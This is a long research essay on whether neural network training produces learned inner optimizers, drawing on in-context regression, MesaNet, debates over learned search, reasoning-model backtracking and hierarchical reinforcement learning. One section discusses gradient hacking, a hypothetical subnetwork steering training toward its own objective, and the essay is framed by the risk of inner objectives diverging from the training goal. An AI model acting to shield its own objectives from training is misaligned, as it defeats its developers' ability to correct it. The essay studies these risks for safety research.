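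These networks also show a mild version of the maze's problem. Gradient descent trained them to predict the next element, and the inner process fits a rule that maps each element to the one after it. The researchers then gave the networks separate examples in the order input, answer, input, answer. The inner process correctly paired each input with its answer, but it also paired each answer with the next input. On the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, where the right weight is 2, it would fit the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 4), for which the best single weight is 14/9, or about 1.6. The networks still learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, and their errors rose briefly before they fell. Training a special separator token to go between the examples improved the results considerably.

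Later work has extended the theory. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) argues that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. This would help explain why training finds the same solution so reliably. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) describes a result that transformers can carry out other standard methods in context, including ridge regression and Lasso, which penalize large weights in different ways. *Softmax $\geq$ Linear* (2025) proposes a related account of how transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify.

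### Do real language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that none of this had been shown for models trained on ordinary text. Even if some setting of the weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent, training on text may not produce that setting. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) raised the similar concern that the equivalence depends on linear attention, regression tasks and tokens that already pair inputs with answers.

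Shen and colleagues first compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because the construction only requires certain products of matrices to have the right values, and the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros.

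Their point about the number of examples is harder to answer. The multiplier of 0.2 in the worked example is the step size divided by the number of examples, which is two. With four examples it would have to be 0.1, and the construction doesn't specify how a model would adjust it to the length of the prompt.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of examples affects LLaMA's predictions. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but when they put eight examples in ten different orders, the predictions varied considerably, and more than when they trained the model on the examples with methods that do depend on order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not every inner optimizer. In a language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, and when several layers each take a step under that restriction, the order of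 the examples can affect the result.

Shen and colleagues also compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning, or training the model further on the same examples. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. Reaching 69% took 512 examples, while the model had about the same accuracy with far fewer examples in its prompt. The two methods also changed the model's most likely next words in different ways. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a familiar task from the prompt and apply what it learned about that task in training, which would involve little new learning.

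Fine-tuning is an imperfect stand-in for the process von Oswald and colleagues describe, though. Their inner optimizer adjusts a small temporary model held in the network's signals, while fine-tuning changes the network's own parameters. Shen and colleagues tried tuning only selected parts of the model but couldn't search all the possible parts. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which seems right. Gradient descent can produce an inner learner of this kind on simple tasks, but the experiments don't establish that language models learn from their prompts this way.

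### Building the inner optimizer by hand

If transformers use many layers to approximate the best fit to their context, engineers could save them the trouble by building a layer that finds it exactly. The researchers behind the 2023 experiments proposed one and called it the mesa-layer. For a single weight, it computes

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the weight from growing too large. On the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), where the fixed gradient step overshot to 4, this gives 20/10, or 2, if $\lambda$ is negligible.

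The first version of the layer processed tokens one at a time, so it was too slow to train at scale. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) found a way to process tokens in parallel and trained language models with up to a billion parameters. Each head in each layer solves its own regression problem at every token, starting from a rough answer and improving it step by step. The layers can also give less weight to older tokens.

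MesaNet is a recurrent model, so it carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, whereas a transformer keeps all earlier tokens available. At a billion parameters, MesaNet scored 45.0% on reasoning tasks that require long context, against 45.5% for a transformer trained on the same data. On tasks that require finding information in the prompt, MesaNet scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%, while the best of the recurrent models without a mesa-layer scored 40.5%. An exact inner optimizer therefore helps, but it doesn't make up for a limited memory.

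The solver normally took 30 steps. When the researchers let each head stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine steps, with no loss in performance. Most layers had one or two heads whose problems became harder as the text grew longer, while the other heads' problems stayed easy.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, takes the idea much further. It describes a whole model, together with its training, as a set of optimization problems at different levels, each with its own stream of data and rate of updating. In these terms, a transformer has only two rates, because its attention layers adapt to every new token and its other main blocks never change after training.

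Behrouz and colleagues' own design, Hope, fills in the range between these extremes with memory blocks that update at several rates. The faster blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slower ones retain knowledge longer, and the model can partly recover what it has forgotten. Hope also has a component that learns its own update rule. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents.

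They also apply the nested description to training methods that engineers already use, such as gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running average of recent slopes. Suppose the average is $m$, the newest slope is $g$, and the update moves $m$ a tenth of the way toward $g$. This is exactly one gradient step, of size 0.1, on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-g)^2$. The description may well help engineers design better training methods. But if every running average is an optimizer, finding one inside a network is very little help in predicting what the network will do.

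*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) uses an older result that runs the worked example in reverse. Any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as if it had kept its starting weights, stored every training input with an error signal, and applied linear attention to the whole collection. In the worked example, the stored inputs are 1 and 2, the error signals are 0.4 and 0.8, and the output for $x$ is $0.4x + 1.6x$, which is $2x$ again. The researchers used this correspondence to turn the update rules of MesaNet and a related model into new methods for training ordinary networks.

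The correspondence also makes it harder to say what counts as an inner optimizer. A layer that attends to examples can produce the same output as a layer whose fixed weights already encode them. Whether the network is learning as it runs depends on whether the examples came from the prompt or from training.

### Does solving a regression make a layer an optimizer?

A single linear attention layer may not qualify as a learned optimizer under the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization". The layer evaluates a formula that happens to equal a gradient step on squared error, much like the line-fitting formula in Sourbut's objection to Wentworth. It doesn't explicitly represent an objective or compare candidates.

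Retargeting is a useful test here. If the layer were to reduce the absolute error instead of the squared error, one step of 0.4 on the original two examples should give a weight of 0.6. The linear layer has no input for choosing the error measure, so someone would have to change its parameters or add machinery, and the result would be a different fixed formula. The layer can be retargeted in a narrower sense, because different examples in the prompt lead it to fit a different line, but its criterion for a good fit stays the same.

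MesaNet's solver can more reasonably be called an optimizer. It starts with a provisional answer, then repeatedly measures the remaining error and improves the answer until the error is small enough. But its objective is still to fit a set of keys and values. It has no model of the consequences of the network's actions and no way to rank outcomes in the world.

In the warehouse, a component like this might learn from the last few seconds of driving how much speed a given motor setting produces on today's floor. If it learns the wrong relationship, the robot will skid or stall. It won't pursue a goal of its own, because nothing in the component concerns parcels, batteries or the building. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues described requires an inner process that selects actions or plans based on their consequences.

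A planner could still use such a component, and an outermost optimizer might rely on thousands of them, so in-context regression is compatible with all four accounts of the robot. The experiments do support the claim that gradient descent can build a process that optimizes locally, and they give no sign of a process above it that directs the whole network. They also give some support to Ruthenis's claim that networks without room to memorize every case must work out new responses as they run. The inner objective in those networks closely resembled the training loss, as he would expect, but the networks had only one task and nothing to trade off against it.

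### Nesting by design and nesting by discovery

MesaNet, like the hand-built hierarchy that plays Atari, is poor evidence about what gradient descent tends to produce. It would contain inner solvers whether or not they were useful, because its designers put one in every head. Training contributes the keys and values, which determine the regression problem each head solves. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. Hope's designers also chose how to divide its memory into levels that update at different rates.

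The transformers trained on synthetic sequences are better evidence, since nobody explicitly trained them to fit a rule to their context. But the researchers chose sequences that such a rule could predict well, and attention layers can easily compute the necessary sums. A different architecture or a less regular task might have led to a different result.

None of these networks has a learned outer optimizer that sets the aims of a learned inner one, the way the robot's job-picker directs its route planner. The first layer of the 2023 transformers comes closest. It joins each element to its neighbor, which determines what the later layers fit, but it follows a fixed copying rule and doesn't select among possible aims.

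Designed nesting is also much easier to inspect. Anyone studying a MesaNet can look up where each solver is and what form its objective takes. Researchers looking for the optimizer in ordinary transformers had to work out mathematically what it might be, then test whether the trained networks matched it.

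## Does training favour search or stored responses?

The transformers that learned to fit a rule to their context had no actions to choose. A network that does choose actions can store a response for each kind of situation, or it can search for a good action when the situation arises. All four accounts of the warehouse robot allow some of both, but Ruthenis's outermost optimizer needs a search at the top, while a robot with drives can work with stored responses alone. If training generally favours one or the other, that would help decide between the accounts.

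### Search as a compressed policy

The best-known argument for search is about compression. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training tends to favour simple networks. When a task demands complicated behaviour, a simple network can still produce it by working out the details as it runs, which requires only a search procedure and an objective.

Their example is a network that trains on one long maze. Suppose the maze has 10,000 junctions with four ways out of each. A list of the correct turns takes 20,000 bits, two per junction. A general path-finding program might take 5,000 bits, however large the maze. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it would produce the path-finder, and the network could then solve mazes it had not trained on.

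Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favor search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. A search that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs costs $f(x)$ bits to build, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

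$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

An extra bit of search is worth building as long as it takes less than $N$ bits of training, because it helps in all $N$ situations. Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. With 20 situations, the best design has one bit of search and 49.5 bits from stored responses in each situation. With 200 situations, the best design uses all 1000 bits of training for search and gets 10 bits in each situation, twice what stored responses alone would give.

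This result depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. In a real warehouse, a good rule for turning corners works in every aisle, so a stored response can pay off in many situations too. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. Their full list of conditions is more useful:

| Condition | Effect on learned optimizers | Reason |
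|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | More likely | Search can find an answer to each new case |
| Complex behavior and pressure for simplicity | More likely | A search procedure is a short way to encode the behavior |
| People in the environment | More likely | Predicting people involves reasoning about optimization, and a network could reuse that machinery |
| A wide range of possible algorithms | More likely | The range is more likely to include a search |
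| Memory that lasts from step to step | More likely | The network can save partial results and keep working |
| An "information funnel", such as DNA | More likely | The funnel forces the design to be compact |
| Narrow tasks | Less likely | Stored responses are enough |
| A penalty on running time | Less likely | Training works out the heuristics in advance |
| Poor reachability | Less likely | Much of a search may have to be in place before it helps |
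| Search that engineers build in | Less likely | The network has less need to learn its own |

Pressure for a short description therefore favours search, while pressure for a short running time works against it. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem can never be a learned optimizer. So the compression argument works only if gradient descent favours short descriptions much more strongly than short running times.

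### Vendrov's reply

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov denied that training favours search. He was responding to Hubinger and colleagues and to a stronger claim by John Wentworth. Wentworth had written that we can probably rule out a collection of drives that switch on in different situations, because it would encode behaviour much less compactly than a search with a simple objective.

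The usual measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that performs a given task, which ignores how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs over 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten cards. He thinks people find short programs natural because a programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's.

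Gradient descent works under a different constraint. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training favours the settings that perform best within these limits. Resources used for search can't also be used for a better stored policy. The result might be a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

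One commenter replied that simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, so training that starts from a random point should tend to land on them. Vendrov answered with the example of a network made of a single square matrix. Almost no random matrix has a description shorter than the matrix itself, although some matrices have short descriptions. He thought large networks generalize well because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a measure of size that differs from program length.

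He made three exceptions. First, in randomized mazes and other settings with few regularities to exploit, stored responses require no fewer resources than search, so a bias toward simplicity could favour search. Second, future training methods might force networks through a bottleneck like the genome. Third, and most relevant here, his argument covers only processes that evaluate several candidates and return the best, so gradient descent might still select for control, even hierarchical control.

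If Vendrov is right, his argument counts against an outermost optimizer that works by search, but not against drives, Powers's hierarchy, or even a single controller at the top of that hierarchy. It also doesn't imply that networks without search will be weak. His example was AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level. He thought it very probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts, but this was a guess about its internals. He was less sure about the network inside AlphaZero, the board-game program, because that network was trained to imitate the results of a search.

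### What a shortcut saves

The strength of Vendrov's objection depends on how expensive search is. Suppose the warehouse robot can move in four directions and the dock is ten moves away. A planner that checks every sequence of ten moves has to cover

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

sequences. If it stores the end point of each one in ten bytes, it needs about 10 megabytes, a hundred times the memory in Vendrov's budget. It could save memory by checking one sequence at a time, but then it would need over a million serial steps instead of 50.

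Now let the planner search from both ends. It works out where the robot could be after five moves, and from which places five more moves would reach the dock. It then looks for a place on both lists. Each half has $4^5 = 1024$ sequences, so it covers

$$2 \times 4^5 = 2048$$

sequences in total, about 500 times fewer. The end points fit in 20 kilobytes. The network still has to compare the two lists, but it can do this in parallel, with about a million simple comparisons.

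A planner on an open floor can do better still by merging routes when they meet. Many sequences end on the same square, since going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north. The million ten-move sequences end on only 121 different squares, so the planner never has to track more than 121 squares at any step.

Both tricks work in any warehouse, for any dock the robot can locate, so a network could learn them once and use them for many goals, as Wentworth expects of general-purpose search. This makes Vendrov's reply much weaker, except where no good general shortcut exists. Searching backward, for example, requires a known end point and a way to work out which moves lead to it. A robot whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible by the end of the shift has no single end point to search back from.

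Vendrov and Wentworth also use the word "search" differently. Vendrov agrees that people solve problems with abstractions and analogies and may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. He would call this "not very search-like", while Wentworth would call it good search. This difference in usage explains part of their disagreement. The rest is about whether gradient descent finds general shortcuts like these or produces responses that work only in the situations covered in training.

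### What small weights measure

Vendrov's point about norms has become easier to examine. Several features of training favor small weights even when engineers don't penalize large ones. If small weights corresponded to short programs, this would support the compression argument. Two recent theorems suggest that this correspondence depends on whether the network can loop, that is, run the same part repeatedly.

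Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, which have no loops and in which each layer adds a correction to a running signal. He proved that a certain weighted sum of the sizes of a network's parameters tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes approximately the same function. A circuit here is an arrangement of simple logical operations, and its size is the number of operations it performs when run. If a search repeats one step a thousand times, the circuit needs a thousand copies of that step.

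This supports Vendrov, and if the conjecture about smallest circuits were true, it would count against learned optimizers in such networks. But keeping Jacot's measure low guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most about the square of the smallest possible. If 1,000 operations were enough, the network could still use about a million, which leaves plenty of room for a wasteful search. Jacot has also not proved that ordinary gradient descent minimizes this measure.

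Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result that points the other way for looped transformers whose weights have limited precision. Let $K(f)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. If $\delta$ is the smallest step between allowed weights, then as $K(f)$ grows,

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

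The left side is the smallest possible sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power $p$ and measured in units of $\delta^p$. If the limit is already accurate for a program of a million bits, the network needs the equivalent of about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. The formula doesn't include running time. A looped network can repeat a step a thousand times with one copy of the weights, so a search with a short program also needs few weights.

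So the compression argument may hold for networks that loop, and Vendrov's reply for networks that don't. But Musat's theorem is only about the best possible setting of the weights, and he says it doesn't describe how training gets there. Even if a compact search had the smallest weights of any solution, training could be unable to reach it through small improving steps.

### The genome is a narrow channel

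Human brains are the usual example of learned optimizers, but evolution could shape them only through genes, which carry little information relative to the brain's size. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs. At two bits per pair, that is about 800 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. That is too little to list the connections, so the genome has to hold compact rules for growing a brain and for letting it learn after birth. A large network has no such limit, because training can adjust each of its billions of weights separately.

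Researchers have tried adding an artificial genome, a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared weights generated this way with directly trained weights. The directly trained weights were harder to compress, especially in the parts that learned the most recent tasks, while the generated weights kept a simple structure throughout. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes such compression as a way to help networks generalize. This supports Vendrov's claim that ordinary training lacks a pressure that evolution had. It doesn't show that the pressure produces search, since a compact set of weights could instead encode a few simple controllers.

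An unfinished post, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, argues that one mutation can start a process that repeats, because a gene can act many times in a lifetime. A standard transformer uses each layer only once as it produces a token, so a search with ten rounds would need ten coordinated copies of the same machinery. According to the post, gradient descent would be very unlikely to produce these copies, because it improves each weight as if the others stayed fixed.

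That last step is too strong, because gradient descent changes all the weights together, and useful repetition can build up gradually if each extra round improves the answer a little. The deeper transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained did learn to improve an answer from layer to layer. The post's author at first thought that research refuted the argument, then decided that it covered only simplified networks and special problems. The argument does work against a search that is useless until all ten rounds are in place.

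Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* brings out another weakness in the evolution analogy. In his model, evolution adjusts a brain's starting state and learning rule, and each generation then learns afresh. Ordinary training is more like a single lifetime with a random starting state and a learning rule that engineers picked. The amounts of data are comparable, at least for language. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children would have heard about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. But the genome was evolution's only way to pass on what worked.

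The human case therefore supports learned search less than it seems to. It shows that selection through a narrow channel, over many lifetimes of learning, can produce a planner. One of Vendrov's commenters objected that a bundle of heuristics could never have built steam engines without long trial and error. This is a good reason to think that search is useful, but it doesn't show that gradient descent builds it.

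### What written reasoning changes

Vendrov wrote before developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length in text before answering. His limit on serial steps applies to one pass through the network, which produces one token. If a pass has 50 serial steps and the model writes 10,000 tokens, the full calculation can have 500,000 serial steps. The model can also use the text it has written as memory.

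A language model uses the same weights for each new token, so it needs only one copy of a search procedure to write out a search step by step. This answers much of the objection about loops and brings language models closer to the networks in Musat's theorem. Musat notes that a transformer can in principle compute anything a computer can if it writes enough intermediate tokens. The compression argument is therefore considerably stronger for these models than for the networks Vendrov had in mind.

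How much a model computes at run time still matters, because each token takes time and money. At ten tokens per sequence, a full search for the warehouse route would take about ten million tokens, while a search from both ends would take about 20,000. Written reasoning makes the shorter search practical but hardly the full one, so a model still needs good shortcuts.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much planning models can do without writing out intermediate steps. They used star-shaped graphs, with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The model sees all the connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the center shows which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the whole branch. It gets credit only for the final answer.

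A small transformer trained from scratch on branches of a single length managed three steps but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. The far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted any result reliably better than guessing as success.

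A shortage of serial steps, which Vendrov's argument predicts, is unlikely to explain these failures. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, yet some that had learned from shorter problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Earlier researchers had also taught small transformers to plan at least 15 steps in a single pass by mixing easy problems with hard ones. The networks had room for the calculation, but training often couldn't find it when partial methods earned no credit, which is the reachability problem on Hubinger and colleagues' list.

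When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the steps, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. They also trained the small transformer to do the written steps internally, a few at a time, and it reached six steps on graphs with two branches. So written reasoning adds computing time and also lets training reward or correct each part of a method separately.

These results come from an unusually simple task, in which tracing a path back from the target involves no choices. The small transformer seems to have learned to use this, since its attention ran backward along the correct branch when it succeeded. Xu and colleagues call the method backtracking, although it never abandons a failed option. It is a general shortcut that removes nearly all need to compare candidates.

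### Does the reasoning contain real search?

In a stricter sense, backtracking means abandoning a line of thought and returning to an earlier choice. Reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else, which looks like search. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a common hypothesis that training leads models to run search algorithms in their own text. Models can learn from written records of searches, and some researchers train them on such records directly. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning teaches efficient backtracking better than imitating worked examples does.

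But reinforcement learning may add less than it appears to. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* also cites evidence that models without this training can match or beat the trained versions if they get many attempts at a problem and need only one correct answer. This suggests that part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making good solutions the model could already find more likely on the first attempt.

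*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside one pair of models. It found a pattern of internal activity in a language model that had no reasoning training. Adding this pattern to the activity of the reasoning version made that version backtrack, but adding it to the original model did not. Training had apparently connected an existing pattern to a new behavior. A heuristic like "change approach when this pattern is strong" could produce much of what looks like search without any part of the network comparing the available options.

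Models can also search in this way but do it badly. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) reports that models make impossible moves, visit states that contribute nothing, or misjudge the current state. It argues that such errors make performance fall exponentially as problems get harder. For example, if a model keeps the right option under consideration with probability 0.9 at each step, it will still have it after ten steps about 35% of the time, and after twenty steps about 12% of the time. The models it tested predate the best current ones, which may be more systematic. The more recent *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used another language model to turn written reasoning about a board game into trees of moves and replies, and describes the planning as short-sighted.

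In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons over several steps without writing words. They tracked its leading answer at each step as it worked through multiple-choice questions. The model typically spread its probability over several answers, then settled on one. In 32% of cases it later changed to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Replacing the wrong answers with implausible ones shortened the period of exploration by 54%.

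The last result is the best evidence of the three, because the researchers changed the options and the process responded as a search should. The difference in accuracy is harder to interpret, since the questions that led to a change may differ from the others. The model also had only a short list of answers to choose from, and weighing evidence for a few given options is simpler than producing plans and predicting where they lead.

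### Measurements that could settle it

*TsuGO* (2026) measures models' written reasoning on life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which a player has to save or capture a group of stones. It converts each model's reasoning into a tree and records how many first moves the model considers, how much it writes about each, how many moves ahead it reads, and how often it jumps between candidates or returns to an earlier one. The prompt doesn't tell the model to search. Some commercial models provide only summaries of their reasoning, which makes the lengths hard to compare.

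A tree of this kind shows what the model wrote, but the model may have chosen its move before writing any of it. Researchers could test this by stopping a model partway through its written search, changing its evaluation of one line of play, and letting it continue. If the written search determines the answer, improving the evaluation of a rejected move should often make the model choose that move, and deleting an irrelevant line should not affect its choice. Researchers have made comparable changes to the internal plans of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

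A second test is to make the problem larger by adding branches and depth, without adding new patterns to recognize. A stored response would use about the same amount of computation on the larger problem until it failed, while a search would use more, and how quickly the computation increased would indicate the search method. In the warehouse example, going from ten moves to twelve multiplies the computation needed for a full search by 16, but for a search from both ends by four.

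The most informative test would change the goal and keep the position the same. Researchers could give a model the same Go problem with an unusual goal, such as losing one stone while saving the rest. A model with a retargetable search should consider different moves and evaluate them against the new goal straight away. If it kept proposing the standard moves, its apparent search would probably depend on responses stored for the standard goal.

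## Does end-to-end training build and keep separate levels?

In the nested warehouse robot, the job-picker sets the route planner's goals. Engineers could build and train the two separately. End-to-end training instead adjusts every part at once to reduce a single loss, and it isn't obvious that this would create parts with their own objectives or preserve such parts if they already existed.

### One loss for every part

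Backpropagation computes the slopes that gradient descent uses. It starts at the loss and works backward through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed to the error.

Take a network with two parameters. An upper part turns the input $x$ into an instruction $h = ax$, and a lower part turns the instruction into an action $y = bh$. If the correct action is $t$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, the slopes are

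$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (y-t)\,b\,x$$

Both contain the same error, $y-t$, and neither has a term for whether the lower part's output matches the upper part's instruction. With $x = 1$ and $t = 5$, a lower part whose output matched its instructions exactly would have $b = 1$, and the upper part would need $a = 5$. But the loss is zero for any $a$ and $b$ whose product is 5. If training starts at $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ and takes small steps, it ends near $a = 1.76$ and $b = 2.84$. The network then makes no error, even though the lower part's output is almost three times every instruction.

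Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) that a part of a network has almost no way to protect an objective that conflicts with the loss. He mainly discussed the "gradient hacker", a hypothetical subnetwork that steers training toward its own objective. If such a subnetwork makes the rest of the network give wrong outputs, gradient descent will weaken the subnetwork's internal workings, its inputs and its connections to the rest, and make the rest less sensitive to it, in the same step.

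Harmful traits can survive more easily under evolution than under gradient descent. Suppose a mutation improves an animal's eyesight, which lowers its "loss" by 3, but also strengthens a wasteful habit, which raises it by 1. The mutation helps overall, so selection can spread both effects. If different parameters control eyesight and the habit, gradient descent has a separate slope for each, so it improves the eyesight and weakens the habit. Genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, accept any change that helps overall, and Millidge expects gradient hackers to be much more evident in them.

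A subnetwork that raises the loss now also can't avoid being changed by lowering the loss later, because each update depends only on the current slopes. For the same reason, a subnetwork isn't protected if changing it would cause a large error. Gradient descent will change it anyway and then correct the error.

Millidge lists some exceptions in practice. Engineers often cap the size of updates, average them over batches of examples, or block gradients in some places, and training moves slowly where the loss is very flat. He thinks engineers could spot most of these weaknesses without understanding the network in detail. He bases his view partly on his failed attempts to build gradient hackers by hand, though he admits these failures might only show a lack of ingenuity.

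The argument is convincing for parts that raise the loss, but it doesn't apply to a separate objective that doesn't raise the loss in training, such as the route planner's objective of minimizing travel time alone when charge never runs short.

Millidge also limits the argument to training in which the network can't influence its future data, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the network can. Reward is a less precise signal than a slope. In the basic policy-gradient method, a robot that picks a good job and then takes a bad route may get the same reward for both choices. These errors average out over many episodes, but until then, behavior that lowers reward can persist in a part of the network.

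### What separate objectives cost

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Thomas Dietterich showed how parts that each do their own job perfectly can do badly together. He studied learners whose programmers had divided a task into subtasks. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits that division. A *recursively optimal* policy meets a weaker standard, in which it does each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given how the subtasks below it behave.

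In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each step costs one point. One subtask is to leave the room and the other is to reach the goal. Suppose the distances are as follows:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A part whose only objective is to leave the room quickly takes the near door, and the robot's whole trip then takes 13 steps instead of 9. Let $p$ be the probability that this part chooses the far door. It takes $3 + 2p$ steps on average to leave the room, while the whole trip takes $13 - 4p$. Training the part to minimize its own steps therefore lowers $p$, while training it to minimize the steps in the whole trip raises $p$. End-to-end training would turn a part that leaves the room quickly into one that leaves by whichever door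 is on the shorter route to the goal.

A programmer could get the same result with separate objectives by penalizing the part 10 points for ending at the near door and 4 points for ending at the far one, but would have to know those penalties in advance. Dietterich noted that an existing method for learning them wasn't always faster than solving the undivided problem.

Separate objectives can also produce much worse failures. Suppose the robot can move back toward the first room, and the second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot steps back into the first room. It then leaves again to complete the first subtask, and goes back and forth forever.

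Dietterich aimed for recursive optimality anyway, because a learner can reuse a subtask that doesn't depend on what comes next. If the goal moved to a spot six steps from both doors, a part that always leaves by the nearer door would get the robot there in 9 steps, while one that had learned to take the far door would need 11. Varied tasks therefore give some reason to keep subtasks separate, though a network could also take the goal's position as an input and use it to choose the door.

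### Options that shrink to a single step

Researchers have tested whether separate levels persist when all of them learn from the same reward. Many of these experiments use options, which are small policies that each run for several steps and have a rule for when to stop. When one stops, a higher-level policy picks the next.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a way to learn the options, their stopping rules and the higher-level policy together from the reward for the whole task. The programmer has to choose only the number of options. The early results suggested that the agent had learned a real hierarchy. In a grid of four rooms, options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as important. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent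 with two options used one mainly for going up and the other for going down.

The options also tended to shrink as training continued. Let $Q$ be the reward the agent expects if it continues with its current option, and $V$ the reward it expects if it chooses again. Training adjusts the chance of stopping according to

$$A = Q - V$$

and raises it when $A$ is negative. If $V$ is the value of the best available option, $A$ can never be positive. Each update then either makes stopping more likely or has no effect, so options drift toward lasting a single step. In theory the agent loses nothing by this, because a policy that chooses afresh at every step can be optimal.

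Bacon and colleagues countered the drift by adding a margin of 0.01 to $A$. If continuing an option is worth 5.000 and the best alternative is worth 5.005, the margin raises $A$ from −0.005 to 0.005, and the option continues. But options that last because of this margin are weak evidence that the task reward favors levels.

The problem has persisted. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a second kind of collapse, in which one option runs all the time, and says finding a more general solution is still an open problem. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) tries to prevent collapse with a bonus for varying how long options last. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) still describes options that stop at nearly every step as a practical difficulty.

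### What the extra level was doing

Engineers can avoid collapse by fixing the levels in advance, and hierarchies of this kind have done well on hard tasks. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, investigated why, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Two-level agents did well, while single-level agents made hardly any progress.

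Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent, a "shadow agent", on the experience that a two-level agent had collected. On three of the four tasks it did about as well as the two-level agent, as long as its training added up rewards over several steps. Most of the benefit of hierarchy therefore came from better exploration. A robot that picks a destination and heads for it for ten steps reaches more places than one that changes direction at random on every step. When they gave ordinary agents exploration methods based on the same idea, those agents became competitive with the hierarchical ones.

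These results cover a few tasks, and the engineers chose both the number of levels and the kind of goal the upper level could set. But the results suggest that a hierarchy can be very useful for learning a skill and unnecessary for performing it.

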